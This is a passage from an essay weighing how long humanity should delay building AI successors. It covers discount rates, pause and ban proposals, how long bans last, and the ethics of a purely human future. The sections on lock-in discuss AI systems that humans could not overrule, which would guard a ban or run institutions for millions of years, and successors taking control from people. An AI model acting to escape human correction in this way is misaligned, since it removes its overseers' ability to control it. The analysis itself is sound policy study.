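| 0.75% | 16 months | 3 years |
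| 0.1% | 10 years | 23 years |
| 0.01% | 100 years | 46 years |
| 0.002% | 500 years | 62 years |

The highest and lowest rates differ by a factor of 500, but the best delays are all shorter than a lifetime. People who disagree this much about the value of a year could still agree to delay for at least the first few years, unless they use the highest rate or doubt that research would make AI safer.

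The stated rates are weak evidence of what people would choose. Nobody has offered a government this trade. Governments already seem to accept large risks from nuclear weapons, but that may show only that they dislike changing course. They might refuse to speed AI up by a year if that added a 0.1 per cent risk, and also refuse to slow it down by a year to remove the same risk.

### One gamble or many

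Opponents of a 1 per cent rate object that a society that followed it consistently would probably be extinct within a century. This is correct if the society takes the gamble every year, because a 1 per cent annual risk compounds to a 63 per cent chance of extinction over a hundred years.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), as Bostrom summarises it, the economist Chad Jones considers a planner deciding how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The planner wants to maximise total well-being, and the best time to switch the AI off depends greatly on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as people get richer.

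To see why, suppose the AI raises incomes by 10 per cent a year, carries a 1 per cent yearly risk, and starts when a year of life is worth six times a year's income. The planner should switch it off when a year of life is worth ten times a year's income, because 10 per cent more income is then worth no more than a 1 per cent chance of losing everything. If every doubling of income brings the same benefit, the planner reaches that point after 40 years, when people are 55 times richer and have run a 33 per cent risk of extinction. If each doubling brings half the benefit of the one before, the planner should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4 per cent.

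Bostrom reports that the planner will tolerate far more total risk if the AI also makes people live longer. This is because another healthy year may be worth as much as the previous one, whereas a second car adds less to a person's life than the first.

If the transition to AI successors happens only once, someone who would accept a 1 per cent risk to avoid a year's delay faces the transition risk once, not 1 per cent every year. The objection that the risk accumulates therefore fails, though it would apply if every new generation of AI brought a new danger of the same size.

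However, the 1 per cent rule sets no limit on the risk of a single transition. If the risk were 80 per cent and each year of research removed only a hundredth of it, waiting another year would lower it by less than one percentage point. Under the rule, people should then build immediately, despite an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe.

Even if the gamble recurred, people who care only about the living would have no reason to keep accepting a 1 per cent risk. They accept that much risk because so many people die each year. If the first successors cured ageing and the death rate fell to one in 1,400, the same reasoning would justify a risk of only about 0.07 per cent to avoid another year's delay, or roughly 7 per cent over a century.

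## Pauses that may not end and bans that may not last

The models so far describe a single decision-maker who picks a stopping rule and follows it. In practice, delaying AI successors would take laws or treaties, and most of the people who had to end the delay would not have designed it. A pause planned for ten years might never end because nobody is willing to end it, and a ban meant to be permanent might collapse within a lifetime.

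### What would end the delay

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and a broad scientific consensus that developers will do it "safely and controllably".

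Polls could show when the public had come to support building superintelligence. For now it favours waiting. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that in the organisers' own polling 64 per cent agreed with the statement and 5 per cent supported the status quo.

A scientific consensus would be harder to recognise, because the statement doesn't specify who would declare it or how many doubters it would allow. There are many now. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a one in ten chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

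Neither condition mentions what humanity loses by waiting. Voters might consider that loss, for instance if they wanted new medicines badly enough, but the scientists would only have to judge whether the technology was safe. Because of the word "controllably", the statement, read literally, might one day permit superintelligent tools but would never permit AI successors, however good they were.

Yudkowsky and Soares have published a model treaty, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Article XV* makes the treaty's duration unlimited and includes no condition that would end it. But in *Why would making humans smarter help?* they write that alignment doesn't look unsolvable to them, only far beyond people of present-day intelligence.

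Under the draft, an executive council of 15 countries would oversee the limits on AI training and could change them by a simple majority. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes might be enough. But the first article would still forbid superintelligence outright. A country that left the treaty to build it would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips, and the remaining members could still act against it if they found evidence of a superintelligence project.

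Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute like Yudkowsky and Soares, propose a similar agreement but suggest how it might end. Researchers would need a record of solving alignment problems over several years, and experts would have to agree that the methods work. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and a development project under worldwide monitoring. They could also insist on solving other problems first, such as unemployment or the concentration of power. The United States and China would govern the agreement at first, because rules are easier to change when few governments have to consent. Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last "potentially decades". They try to limit what people lose by letting them keep using existing AI, but none of their suggested conditions for ending the halt concerns the losses from waiting. Each extra condition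 also makes it less likely that humanity will ever meet them all.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, combines a pause with a ban. The pause on advanced AI would end once a new federal department had written safety rules and set up a way to review models, according to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. This condition is easy to meet, since a department can write rules even if no one knows how to make AI safe. Companies would then need the department's approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

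The proposed ban on superintelligence has no ending condition. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes it as permanent. It would cover any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, even one proven harmless. Casar told reporters that he was excited about medical breakthroughs from AI, but he expects them from systems the bill would still allow. A later Congress could repeal the ban, and the current one has not yet decided whether to pass it. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought the bill was unlikely to pass.

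Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rejects both a pause and a ban. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. In November he added, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that nobody can reduce the risks to zero.

Amodei's plan includes a waiting period, which Lifland (2026) quotes in full in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. After training a much more capable model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The wait has a fixed length and doesn't require anyone to certify safety, though a government agency could lengthen it substantially. Amodei would also let the government block a model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. If officials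 blocked one model after another on those grounds, the result would be an indefinite halt, and the plan doesn't state how much weight they should give to delay when judging risk.

### How a pause becomes permanent

A pause can become permanent because its ending condition is impossible to meet. Scher and colleagues point out that researchers can test alignment methods on weak systems and learn from their failures, but a failure in a system strong enough to take over would be final. Even a good record on weak systems can't prove that the methods will work on strong ones, so people who insist on proof beforehand may wait forever. A ban could make this worse if it discouraged young scientists from entering the field, because fewer people would then do the research needed to justify lifting it.

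California has had a ban of this kind on new nuclear power stations since 1976. The ban lifts when the state's Energy Commission finds that the federal government has approved a demonstrated way to permanently dispose of high-level waste. Congress later chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the burial site, but local opposition stalled the project, and the ban was still in force in 2025. Californians couldn't meet this reasonable-sounding condition by themselves, and the federal politicians who could meet it had little to gain by doing so.

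Officials also have personal reasons to keep saying no. If they approve a system that causes a disaster, they will be blamed. If they delay a good one, most of the people who die in the meantime will never know that it could have saved them. Nuclear power is again an example. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that it had prevented about 1.8 million deaths by replacing fuels that pollute the air. Nobody can name the people it saved, but the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island is famous even though it killed no one at the time.

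The marginal rule gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. Suppose that a year of waiting loses 0.1 per cent of the future's value, but officials are blamed for only a thousandth of that loss and for the whole of any catastrophe. They will then behave as if the yearly loss were one in a million. In the earlier example, where research reduces the risk ever more slowly, they would wait 990 years instead of 22. Officials could do this without being careless or dishonest, just by responding to the blame they expect.

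Over time, a ban also creates groups that benefit from keeping it. The draft treaty would set up an international agency with divisions for tracking chips and controlling research, and its staff would lose much of their work if the ban ended. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, companies could continue to sell existing AI systems but nobody could train much more powerful ones, so the owners of the best systems would be protected from better competitors. Chipmakers and frustrated developers would lobby against the ban. But companies that can't do business eventually close or move into other work, while the agency and the protected companies would remain.

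Bostrom says a pause could backfire if a brief moratorium hardened into a "de facto permaban", or if governments kept extending it without ever making it permanent. One reason he suggests is that people often give far more weight to today than to tomorrow, but hardly distinguish between two days in the distant future. A swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water may therefore keep deciding to go in a little later. Likewise, people might agree to launch superintelligence in ten years, then find when the day came that they would rather not do it today.

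The other possibility requires no such inconsistency. The people with influence over the launch may always be healthy and not very old, so that waiting a few decades suits them. By then, another healthy generation will have replaced them, with its own reasons for waiting. The old and the sick, who want to launch sooner, would never get to decide.

Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement. A company that pauses alone has to resume when a rival catches up. A national moratorium can last longer, and he considers it more likely to become permanent if it results from a popular movement against AI than from a technical decision. An international ban with strict enforcement carries the greatest risk of permanence, because development could not continue elsewhere. Anyone who wants a long pause that eventually ends therefore faces a tradeoff, since stronger enforcement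 leaves fewer people able to break the pause or to force its supporters to end it.

Whether a pause continues or ends when nobody acts also matters. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), another bill from Sanders, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Anyone who wanted to prolong the halt would only have to keep Congress from agreeing on that law. Amodei's waiting period, by contrast, ends unless somebody extends it.

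Scientists deliberately ended the 1970s moratorium on some genetic engineering experiments. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and called for a meeting to discuss the dangers. At that meeting, held at Asilomar in California the following February, scientists agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the danger of each experiment, while putting off the most hazardous ones. Nobody had proved that the research was safe. The pause ended after seven months because it had a review date and the reviewers wanted to get back to work.

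That last reason should worry anyone who thinks the danger from AI is real. Scientists who wanted to resume their research were judging whether it was safe to do so. No disaster followed, and regulators later relaxed the rules, but this may only mean the danger was small to begin with.

### Pauses that end too soon

Many critics of Amodei's plan have the opposite fear from Bostrom's, that the delay would be too short. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days after every improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, reach a similar result for superintelligence. The delay is short because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly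 worse, while the newest one waits. Both estimates come from versions of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so they don't confirm each other independently.

If research removes a tenth of the remaining danger each year, as in the earlier example, 126 days of research would reduce a transition risk of 10 per cent to about 9.7 per cent. The best wait in that example was 23 years. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which would require an agreement with China because the American lead is much too short. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that lead at about six months.

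Anthropic has promised to try a shorter waiting period of 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, could hardly find words for how inadequate he thought this was. He compares the company to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour who offers to slow to 85, when the only safe course is to stop.

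A badly timed pause may be worse than no pause. Bostrom notes that computer hardware and algorithms could keep improving while governments forbid large AI projects. When the pause ended, developers could leap to much more powerful systems without the experience they would have gained from intermediate ones. And if the pause came so early that there was little to learn from it, people might conclude that pausing was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. To avoid both problems, a government would need to know roughly when dangerous systems were coming. Scher and colleagues consider such forecasts unreliable and would rather stop too early than too late.

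### How long a ban could last

A decision never to build successors lasts only if every later government upholds it. If a ban has the same small chance *f* of failing each year, the chance that it lasts *t* years is about e^(−*ft*), so it has a 50% chance of lasting about ln 2/*f* years.

| Yearly chance of failure | Even chance of lasting | Chance of lasting 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | practically none |
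| 0.1% | about 700 years | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 70,000 years | 90% |
| 7 in 100 million | ten million years | 99.9% |

Nobody knows the right value of *f*, and some bans may be much sturdier than others. Suppose we expect a failure rate of 0.1 per cent a year on average, with low rates more likely than high ones (an exponential distribution again). The chance of a ban lasting ten million years is then about 1 in 10,000. That is far higher than with a known rate of 0.1 per cent, but still too low to count on a ban being permanent.

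Past bans have failed at a much higher rate than 0.1 per cent a year. The notes to the draft treaty mention the 1987 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up intermediate-range missiles indefinitely. The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of breaking it. Several American states had laws on nuclear power much like California's, and Wisconsin repealed its own in 2016 after 33 years. The condition for ending the ban hadn't been met, because the federal government still had nowhere to bury the waste. Wisconsin's legislators had stopped caring about that condition, and a later parliament might likewise stop caring whether scientists had reached a consensus about superintelligence.

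The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons has lasted longer, but it has not fully stopped the spread. India, Pakistan and North Korea tested their first bombs after it came into force in 1970, which makes three new nuclear powers in 56 years. If countries broke a ban on superintelligence at that rate, it would have an even chance of being broken within about 13 years, and one breach might be enough to defeat its purpose. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI treaty, because India and Pakistan never joined the nuclear treaty, whereas the AI treaty would deny advanced chips to countries that didn't join. But a superintelligence may become much easier to build than a bomb.

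Scher and colleagues report that the computation needed to train an AI system to a given level has fallen by about two-thirds each year. They would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. A single H100, the chip that the draft treaty uses as its yardstick, would need about 32 years to perform that many at full speed. After ten more years of progress at the same rate, the same chip could train an equally capable system in under five hours. Inspectors can watch a few thousand data centres but not every computer. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict AI research as well as computing power, though they say they are not excited about it. A permanent ban would have to keep thousands of people from making new discoveries, and people would still know the ones already made.

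What happens when a ban fails also affects whether it was worth having. If *h* is the yearly risk that something else destroys humanity first, the chance that the ban will fail while there are still people around to break it is

*f* / (*f* + *h*)

With *f* at 0.1 per cent and only natural hazards of one in a million a year, this is 99.9 per cent. So a supposedly permanent ban would almost certainly end with somebody building successors. The builders might be a secret project or a country at war, and they might have little safety research to use, because a society that never intends to build successors has little reason to study how to do it well. If they faced a 50 per cent risk of failure where a careful project today would face 10 per cent, the ban would have reduced the chance of success from 90 per cent to about 50. Someone who favours a permanent ban therefore has a strong reason to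 keep funding research on how to build successors safely, even while hoping that nobody will use it.

### Enforcing a ban for ever

Bostrom gave a more general reason to doubt that a ban would be permanent in his 2009 essay *The Future of Humanity*. According to his technological completion conjecture, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. There are usually several ways to achieve something important and many people who would benefit, so given enough time, someone is likely to succeed.

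This is a conjecture about what eventually happens and gives no dates, so a thousand-year ban wouldn't refute it. A world government that blocked a single technology while allowing the others to advance would be a direct counterexample, and the conjecture's main weakness here is that it doesn't show such a government is impossible. But it does point to the difficulty of such a ban, since progress in brain science, mathematics or computer hardware could open new routes to superintelligence, including some that need far fewer chips than today's methods. Stopping all research would close these routes, but stagnation has its own dangers.

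To resist this pressure for ten million years, a government would need to be far more stable than any in history. In the 2022 report *AGI and Lock-In*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman considered what could make an institution that stable. Human institutions drift because their leaders die, the next leaders want different things, and people reinterpret the founding rules. Advanced AI could avoid all of this. Its operators could copy it exactly and store its goals with enough backups to correct any errors. An unaltered copy of the original system could settle disputes about what the founders meant. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution run this way could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, once nobody was strong enough to overthrow it.

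If they are right, the most plausible way to enforce a permanent ban on AI successors is to build something very like one. If people could overrule the AI system guarding the ban, the ban would last only as long as they wanted it to, and the system would add little to its durability. If they could not overrule it, the system would determine which futures were open to humanity, which makes it an AI successor on the definition used here. Building it would carry its own transition risk, and any mistake in its goals would last as long as the ban. Simpler programs that only looked for hidden data centres would be much less dangerous, but a government would still have to be willing to shut down any they found.

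## Whether never building is a coherent or attractive end

If a ban on AI successors did hold for ever, people would judge the result differently depending on why they wanted the ban. Someone who delayed to protect an astronomically large future would ask how much of that future humans could have on their own, but people who never cared about astronomical numbers might think a purely human future is worth keeping even if it stays small.

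### Giving up the future to protect it

On the total view, waiting is worthwhile because it improves the odds of reaching a vast future. If only successors can bring that future about, never building them defeats the purpose of waiting. Refusing to build them could still be right if the odds of success are low enough or the possible loss is large enough.

Let a successful transition be worth 1 and extinction 0, and let *v* be the value of the best future humanity could have without successors. If every failure is worth 0, the expected value of building equals the chance that the transition succeeds. Never building is therefore better only when *v* exceeds that chance.

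Bostrom's 2013 account of existential risk counts permanent stagnation as a catastrophe, which implies that *v* may be very small. Humanity stagnates in this sense if it never reaches technological maturity, meaning capabilities that give close to the maximum achievable economic productivity and control over nature. In one version, which he called plateauing, progress levels off permanently somewhat above today's level, and this counts as a catastrophe even if nobody dies early.

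In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, two researchers on catastrophic risk, object to building this judgement into the definition of a risk. Some people would be content with a modest, stable human society, and scholars who define that society as a catastrophe have decided a moral question in advance. Cremer and Kemp would separate the ethics of extinction from the ethics of choosing between kinds of society. They have a point. Anyone who argues that never building is wrong because it is an existential catastrophe is assuming that the human future would be worth little, which is what they need to show.

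Bostrom's estimates from 2003 give a rough idea of *v* on the total view. Each second of delay loses about 10²⁹ lives if the future contains simulated minds, but only 10¹³ if it contains biological humans alone. The populations behind these figures differ by a factor of 10¹⁵. The figures themselves differ by a factor of 10¹⁶ because he rounded the first up and the second down. The table assumes that each future lasts equally long and that all the lives are equally good.

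| Future without AI successors | People alive at once | Value compared with a full digital future |
|---|---|---|
| Ten billion people on Earth | 10¹⁰ | 10⁻²⁸ |
| Ten billion people around each star in the supercluster | 10²³ | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Human minds running on computers around each star | 10³⁸ | 1 |

On the total view, if failure is no worse than extinction and humans can't reach the stars or become digital by themselves, building AI successors with a one in a trillion chance of success has a higher expected value than never building them. Few people would accept that gamble, and someone who ignores very small probabilities can refuse it. But someone who ignores only chances below one in a million would still have to prefer building to never building if the chance of success were one in a thousand. If the odds might improve, waiting would be better than either. Under these assumptions, never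 building is right only if success is almost impossible.

### When failure is worse than extinction

Successors that filled the galaxies with minds in agony would be worse than having neither successors nor humans. If such outcomes are possible, never building successors can be the better choice even when *v* is practically zero.

Suppose that building has a 99 per cent chance of an outcome worth 1 and a 1 per cent chance of one worth −100. The expected value is

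0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

and never building, at about 0, is slightly better. This result is fragile. If research cut the chance of the terrible outcome from 1 per cent to 0.9, building would be worth about 0.09, and at half a per cent it would be worth almost 0.5. The example therefore supports "never" only if nobody can reduce the risk by even a tenth of a percentage point. Otherwise it supports waiting, and the wait might be short.

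It is also hard to know whether −100 is reasonable. If a given amount of matter and energy could produce about as much misery as happiness, the worst future would be about as bad as the best is good. Its value would then be about −1, and never building would be the better choice only if the terrible outcome were more likely than success.

Many people reject this symmetry and wouldn't accept an hour of the worst torture in return for a hundred hours of the greatest pleasure. But that preference may reflect how evolution shaped human feelings. A single injury can end an animal's chances of having offspring, whereas no single meal improves them as much, so intense pain is more useful than equally intense pleasure. Designed minds wouldn't have to share this history. Someone may still hold that suffering matters more than equally intense happiness, and no fact about evolution refutes that.

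The figure of −100 also requires suffering on a vast scale. If only a hundredth of the resources in the terrible future went to producing misery and the rest to nothing of value, and misery counted a hundred times as much as happiness, the total would be −1. The total would reach −100 only if something filled nearly the whole future with suffering, on purpose or out of indifference. The two most discussed failures, extinction and a universe of unconscious machines, are both worth 0.

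Never building doesn't guarantee a future free of such things either. Humans have run slave societies and death camps without AI. A human civilisation that spread through space might take its cruelties with it, in which case *v* would be negative. If a ban eventually failed, the AI risk would also return. People whose main concern is suffering should compare the two futures instead of assuming that the human one is harmless.

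### If value levels off

The case for building weakens if the value of the future doesn't grow in proportion to its size. Perhaps a thousand flourishing planets are better than one, but not a thousand times better. Suppose a human future is worth half as much as the best future with successors, and a failed transition is worth nothing. Never building is then better than building whenever the risk of failure is above 50 per cent. If a human future is worth nine-tenths as much, the threshold falls to 10 per cent.

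Even so, a high risk today isn't enough to justify never building successors. If the risk starts at 60 per cent and research removes a tenth of what remains each year, it drops below 50 per cent in less than two years. Abstaining for ever is best only if research will never bring the risk below the threshold.

How early would value have to level off for a human future to be worth half of the maximum? One simple formula gives a future with *n* lives the value

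*n* / (*n* + *K*)

which rises quickly at first and then flattens out. It reaches one half when *n* equals *K*. At the present rate of about 130 million births a year, and with Ord's estimate of human-made risk, humanity could expect to last roughly 1,500 years and produce 200 billion more people. For that future to be worth half of the maximum, *K* would have to be 200 billion, which is less than twice the number of people born so far.

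Now suppose humanity makes itself safe from everything except natural hazards and lasts a million years. With the same *K*, its future would be worth about 99.8 per cent of the maximum, and any transition risk above roughly 0.15 per cent would favour never building. On the total view, lowering the other dangers justifies a longer wait. If value levels off this early, lowering them can also remove most of the reason to build at all.

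Bostrom anticipated this kind of view. His conclusions hold most simply when value is "aggregative", meaning that one person's welfare doesn't count for less because many other people are also happy. The formula above breaks that rule, because the trillionth person adds far less to the total than the first even if both enjoy life equally. Some other goods more plausibly level off. Bostrom's example is diversity, and a billion more cultures would presumably repeat much of what earlier ones had done.

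He replied that one component of value can level off without changing the conclusion, provided that some significant component keeps adding up. Whether he is right depends on how we combine the components. If every happy life adds a fixed amount, however small, enough lives will eventually outweigh any component that has a ceiling. But suppose we give diversity and number of lives half the weight each, and a successful digital future gets full marks on both. A human future that gets half marks on diversity and almost nothing on number of lives then scores about a quarter overall, so never building is better if the transition risk is above 75 per cent. We can't work out from the arithmetic alone which way of combining the components is correct.

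A person's own well-being might also level off. Bostrom observed that someone as rich as Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than people with much less. He thought advanced technology might change this by giving people new ways to turn resources into well-being, such as greater mental powers or far longer lives. If so, even people who doubt that more lives are always better could find great value in a future that humans as they are now can't reach.

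### A large future without AI successors

Bostrom's higher estimate counts simulated human minds, so it doesn't require AI successors. Humans might reach that future by uploading, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run the same mind on a computer. If uploading works, humanity could refuse to build AI successors and lose little or no value on the total view.

Uploading human minds is a distant prospect. In 2024 a large group of scientists published the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram alone would not be a working mind. Uploading would also have a transition risk. If digital hardware can't support experience, an uploaded human would have none, and people might scan themselves out of existence without anyone noticing. The research could also defeat the purpose of the ban, because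 scientists who understood how the brain computes, but couldn't yet copy a particular person, might use what they knew to build an artificial mind first.

Biological enhancement would keep more of what makes us human. Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated in 2014 that parents who chose the best of ten embryos could raise their child's IQ by at most about 11 points. Repeating this over many generations might produce people far more capable than anyone alive today. That would take centuries, but the delay hardly matters if humanity is otherwise safe. Enhanced people might then decide to build AI successors, however, and Yudkowsky and Soares hope for roughly this, with enhanced people able to do it safely.

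Ordinary humans might instead settle other stars. This would protect them from most natural disasters and satisfy anyone who thinks value levels off, though on Bostrom's figures they would achieve only a tiny fraction of what digital minds could. It would also make a ban on successors harder to enforce, because a colony ten light years away could build them a decade before anyone on Earth found out, and no human government could control distant colonies.

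The versions of "never" that preserve an astronomical future are therefore not what most people who dislike AI successors have in mind. After a million years of copying and editing themselves, uploaded humans might resemble us less than today's chatbots do. Their human ancestry makes no difference on the total view, though it may be decisive for someone who wants humanity to continue.

### Would safe successors be acceptable?

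Many people have argued for giving up AI successors, or technologies that would lead to them, without appealing to astronomical stakes. We can test whether such an argument supports "never" or only "not yet" by supposing that success is guaranteed and seeing whether the objection remains.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, brought the word "relinquishment" into this debate in 2000. He worried that the products of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might copy themselves, so that one accident or attack could spread without limit. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, but he thought knowledge alone might be enough to cause mass destruction with these technologies. He concluded that humanity should stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. To show that this was possible, he pointed to the United States, which had given up its biological weapons without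 waiting for other countries to do the same.

*Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply to Joy on the website of a group that favours using technology to enhance humans, called relinquishment unrealistic and accused him of ignoring earlier work on the subject. Joy's example of biological weapons is also weaker than it looks, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty against them in 1972 and then ran a huge secret programme to make them. The weapons also had little commercial value, whereas advanced AI would have a great deal. Joy recognised the commercial difficulty and proposed inspections and a code of ethics under which scientists would refuse dangerous work and report others who did it.

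Most of Joy's argument is about danger, so most of it no longer applies if success is guaranteed. The same is true of the case Nate Sharpe, a writer on AI risk, made in 2025. Sharpe argued that humanity should not build artificial general intelligence (AGI) until people are far more confident that it is safe, and he wanted the option of "maybe ever" to be open to discussion. He thought narrower systems could provide many of the benefits in the meantime. He also complained that optimistic accounts of a world with AGI usually skip the hardest part, getting there safely.

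Cremer and Kemp make a related complaint, that scholars of existential risk tend to treat technological progress as inevitable and so neglect the option of stopping it. Bostrom's conjecture that humanity will eventually obtain every important capability is an example. The criticism has lost some force since they made it in 2021, because there are now draft treaties and a bill in the US Congress that would stop superintelligence. But it still identifies a real gap, because someone who takes the technology's arrival for granted will study how to make it safe without asking whether it is worth having.

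In his 2003 book *Enough*, the environmental writer Bill McKibben argues that much of what makes a life meaningful depends on human limits. The book is mainly about engineering the genes of future children, but it also discusses intelligent machines. Finishing a marathon would mean much less to a runner whose parents had paid for genes that kept them from tiring than to one who might have failed. If machines did everything better than people could, McKibben would expect a similar loss across the whole of life. Guaranteeing that the machines were safe would not answer his objection to building them, because he expects the loss to come from how well they work.

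But people already lead meaningful lives while others outdo them. Chess players kept playing after computers became unbeatable, and millions of people run marathons with no chance of winning. McKibben could reply that games are a small part of life, and that raising a family or healing the sick matters partly because others need us to do it. Teslo (2026) shares this worry in *Handing over humanity* and finds almost no satisfying account of how people would remain useful to one another.

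McKibben's position also rules out some ways humans might achieve a vast future by themselves. He rejects enhancement for much the same reasons he rejects intelligent machines. Someone who agrees with him can't also reassure proponents of the total view that enhanced or uploaded humans will fill the galaxies.

### Consent and continuity

Torres (2026) objects in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* that AI companies impose extremely dangerous technology on people who haven't agreed to it. This objection is serious even if one expects the technology to work, just as a surgeon who operates on someone without permission wrongs them even if the operation goes well.

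The need for consent doesn't justify a permanent ban, because people might consent to building successors. What would count as consent is also unclear. Eight billion people will never agree unanimously, and if a majority is enough, the minority still has to live in a world they voted against. Later generations can't vote at all. A permanent ban has the same problems, since a patient who might have lived with better medicine didn't agree to do without it. But people who come to regret a ban can usually repeal it, while they may be unable to take control back from successors.

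Some people care more about humanity continuing than about how it decides. The essay *Keep The Future Human* predicts that superintelligence would end the human-run world. It proposes building AI that is highly capable, general or autonomous, or perhaps any two of these, but not systems that combine all three at the level of the best humans. That combination would let machines replace people altogether.

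Teslo distinguishes people who welcome human extinction, as long as something better follows, from a larger group who want humanity to survive under the direction of a benevolent AI. Teslo finds even the second future close to a dystopia, because people would live comfortably in a civilisation they no longer controlled. The essay quotes an opposing view from the writer Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's, if people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. Teslo asks how they could ever be sure of that. This doubt is reasonable, but it concerns safety. If safety were guaranteed, the remaining objection would be the wish to stay in charge.

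That wish may be just a prejudice in favour of our own species, and Barnett considers it largely arbitrary. Defenders of a peaceful handover also point out that groups can lose power without becoming worse off. European aristocrats lost much of their influence during the industrial revolution, but many went on to live better than their ancestors had. A weakness of the comparison is that aristocrats lost power to people who had much the same needs, and who had families and died as they did. The aristocrats also kept a vote.

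The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended this sort of attachment more generally, arguing that when something valuable already exists, we have a reason to keep it even if we could replace it with something somewhat better. Most people would not let someone destroy an old building or a language merely to replace it with a slightly better one. If humanity has this kind of value, replacing it would be a loss even if its successors lived better lives.

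Cohen's reason can be outweighed, though, and he didn't claim that we should keep every valuable thing no matter what. Someone who accepts his reason could still build successors if their future would be much better than a human one, or if they would live alongside people instead of replacing them. The argument doesn't rule out building successors, but it sets a higher standard for doing so than the total view does.

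### What refusal would mean for other people

At the present death rate, about six billion people would die in each century without AI successors. Nobody knows how many of those deaths could be prevented only by AI successors. If narrow AI and ordinary medicine stopped ageing within a hundred years, never building successors would add few deaths after that. If only successors could stop ageing, the decision never to build them would mean that every later generation also grew old and died.

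Joy and McKibben were both prepared to accept human mortality. Joy warned against pursuing near-immortality without considering how it might affect the risk of extinction. But accepting one's own death is different from refusing treatment on someone else's behalf. A ban would apply to everyone, including the parents of a child with cancer.

If humanity never built AI successors, it would also have to face pandemics, nuclear weapons and asteroids without their possible help. At Ord's estimate of human-made risk, humanity would probably last one or two thousand years. A permanent human future is therefore attractive only as part of a much larger project to make the world safe. Never building successors might, however, remove the risk from unaligned AI, which Ord considers the largest single danger.

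Another problem with never building AI successors is the coercion it could require. In his vulnerable world hypothesis, Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, one of which might be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He suggested that extensive surveillance and strong global governance could protect humanity from such a technology. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* concludes that giving a world government this much power would probably raise existential risk overall. One reason to take this seriously is that if a world government became a tyranny, there would be no other state to defeat it or take in people who wanted to leave.

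Enforcing a ban on AI successors alone takes less power than enforcing one on every technology that could destroy civilization, at least until people can build successors on ordinary computers. The ban would stop a few thousand researchers from doing work they want to do, but that work could kill people who had no part in it if the transition failed.

A permanent ban on building AI successors would also bind later generations, who might know far more than we do. They might have a sound theory of consciousness and centuries of experience with safe AI. They might also be dying out, with successors as their only way to leave anything behind. It is hard to see why a generation that understands so little about AI should make the final decision. The same objection applies at least as strongly to a generation that builds successors today.

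### The argument over handing over

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had told a Harvard audience in October that the industry had reached a "silent consensus" that machines would replace humans as the main force in society. He said people shared this view because they thought the change was inevitable, not because they thought it was good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Ball urged his listeners to reject it. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), a published version of the lecture, considers how people can keep control of their institutions as AI becomes more capable.

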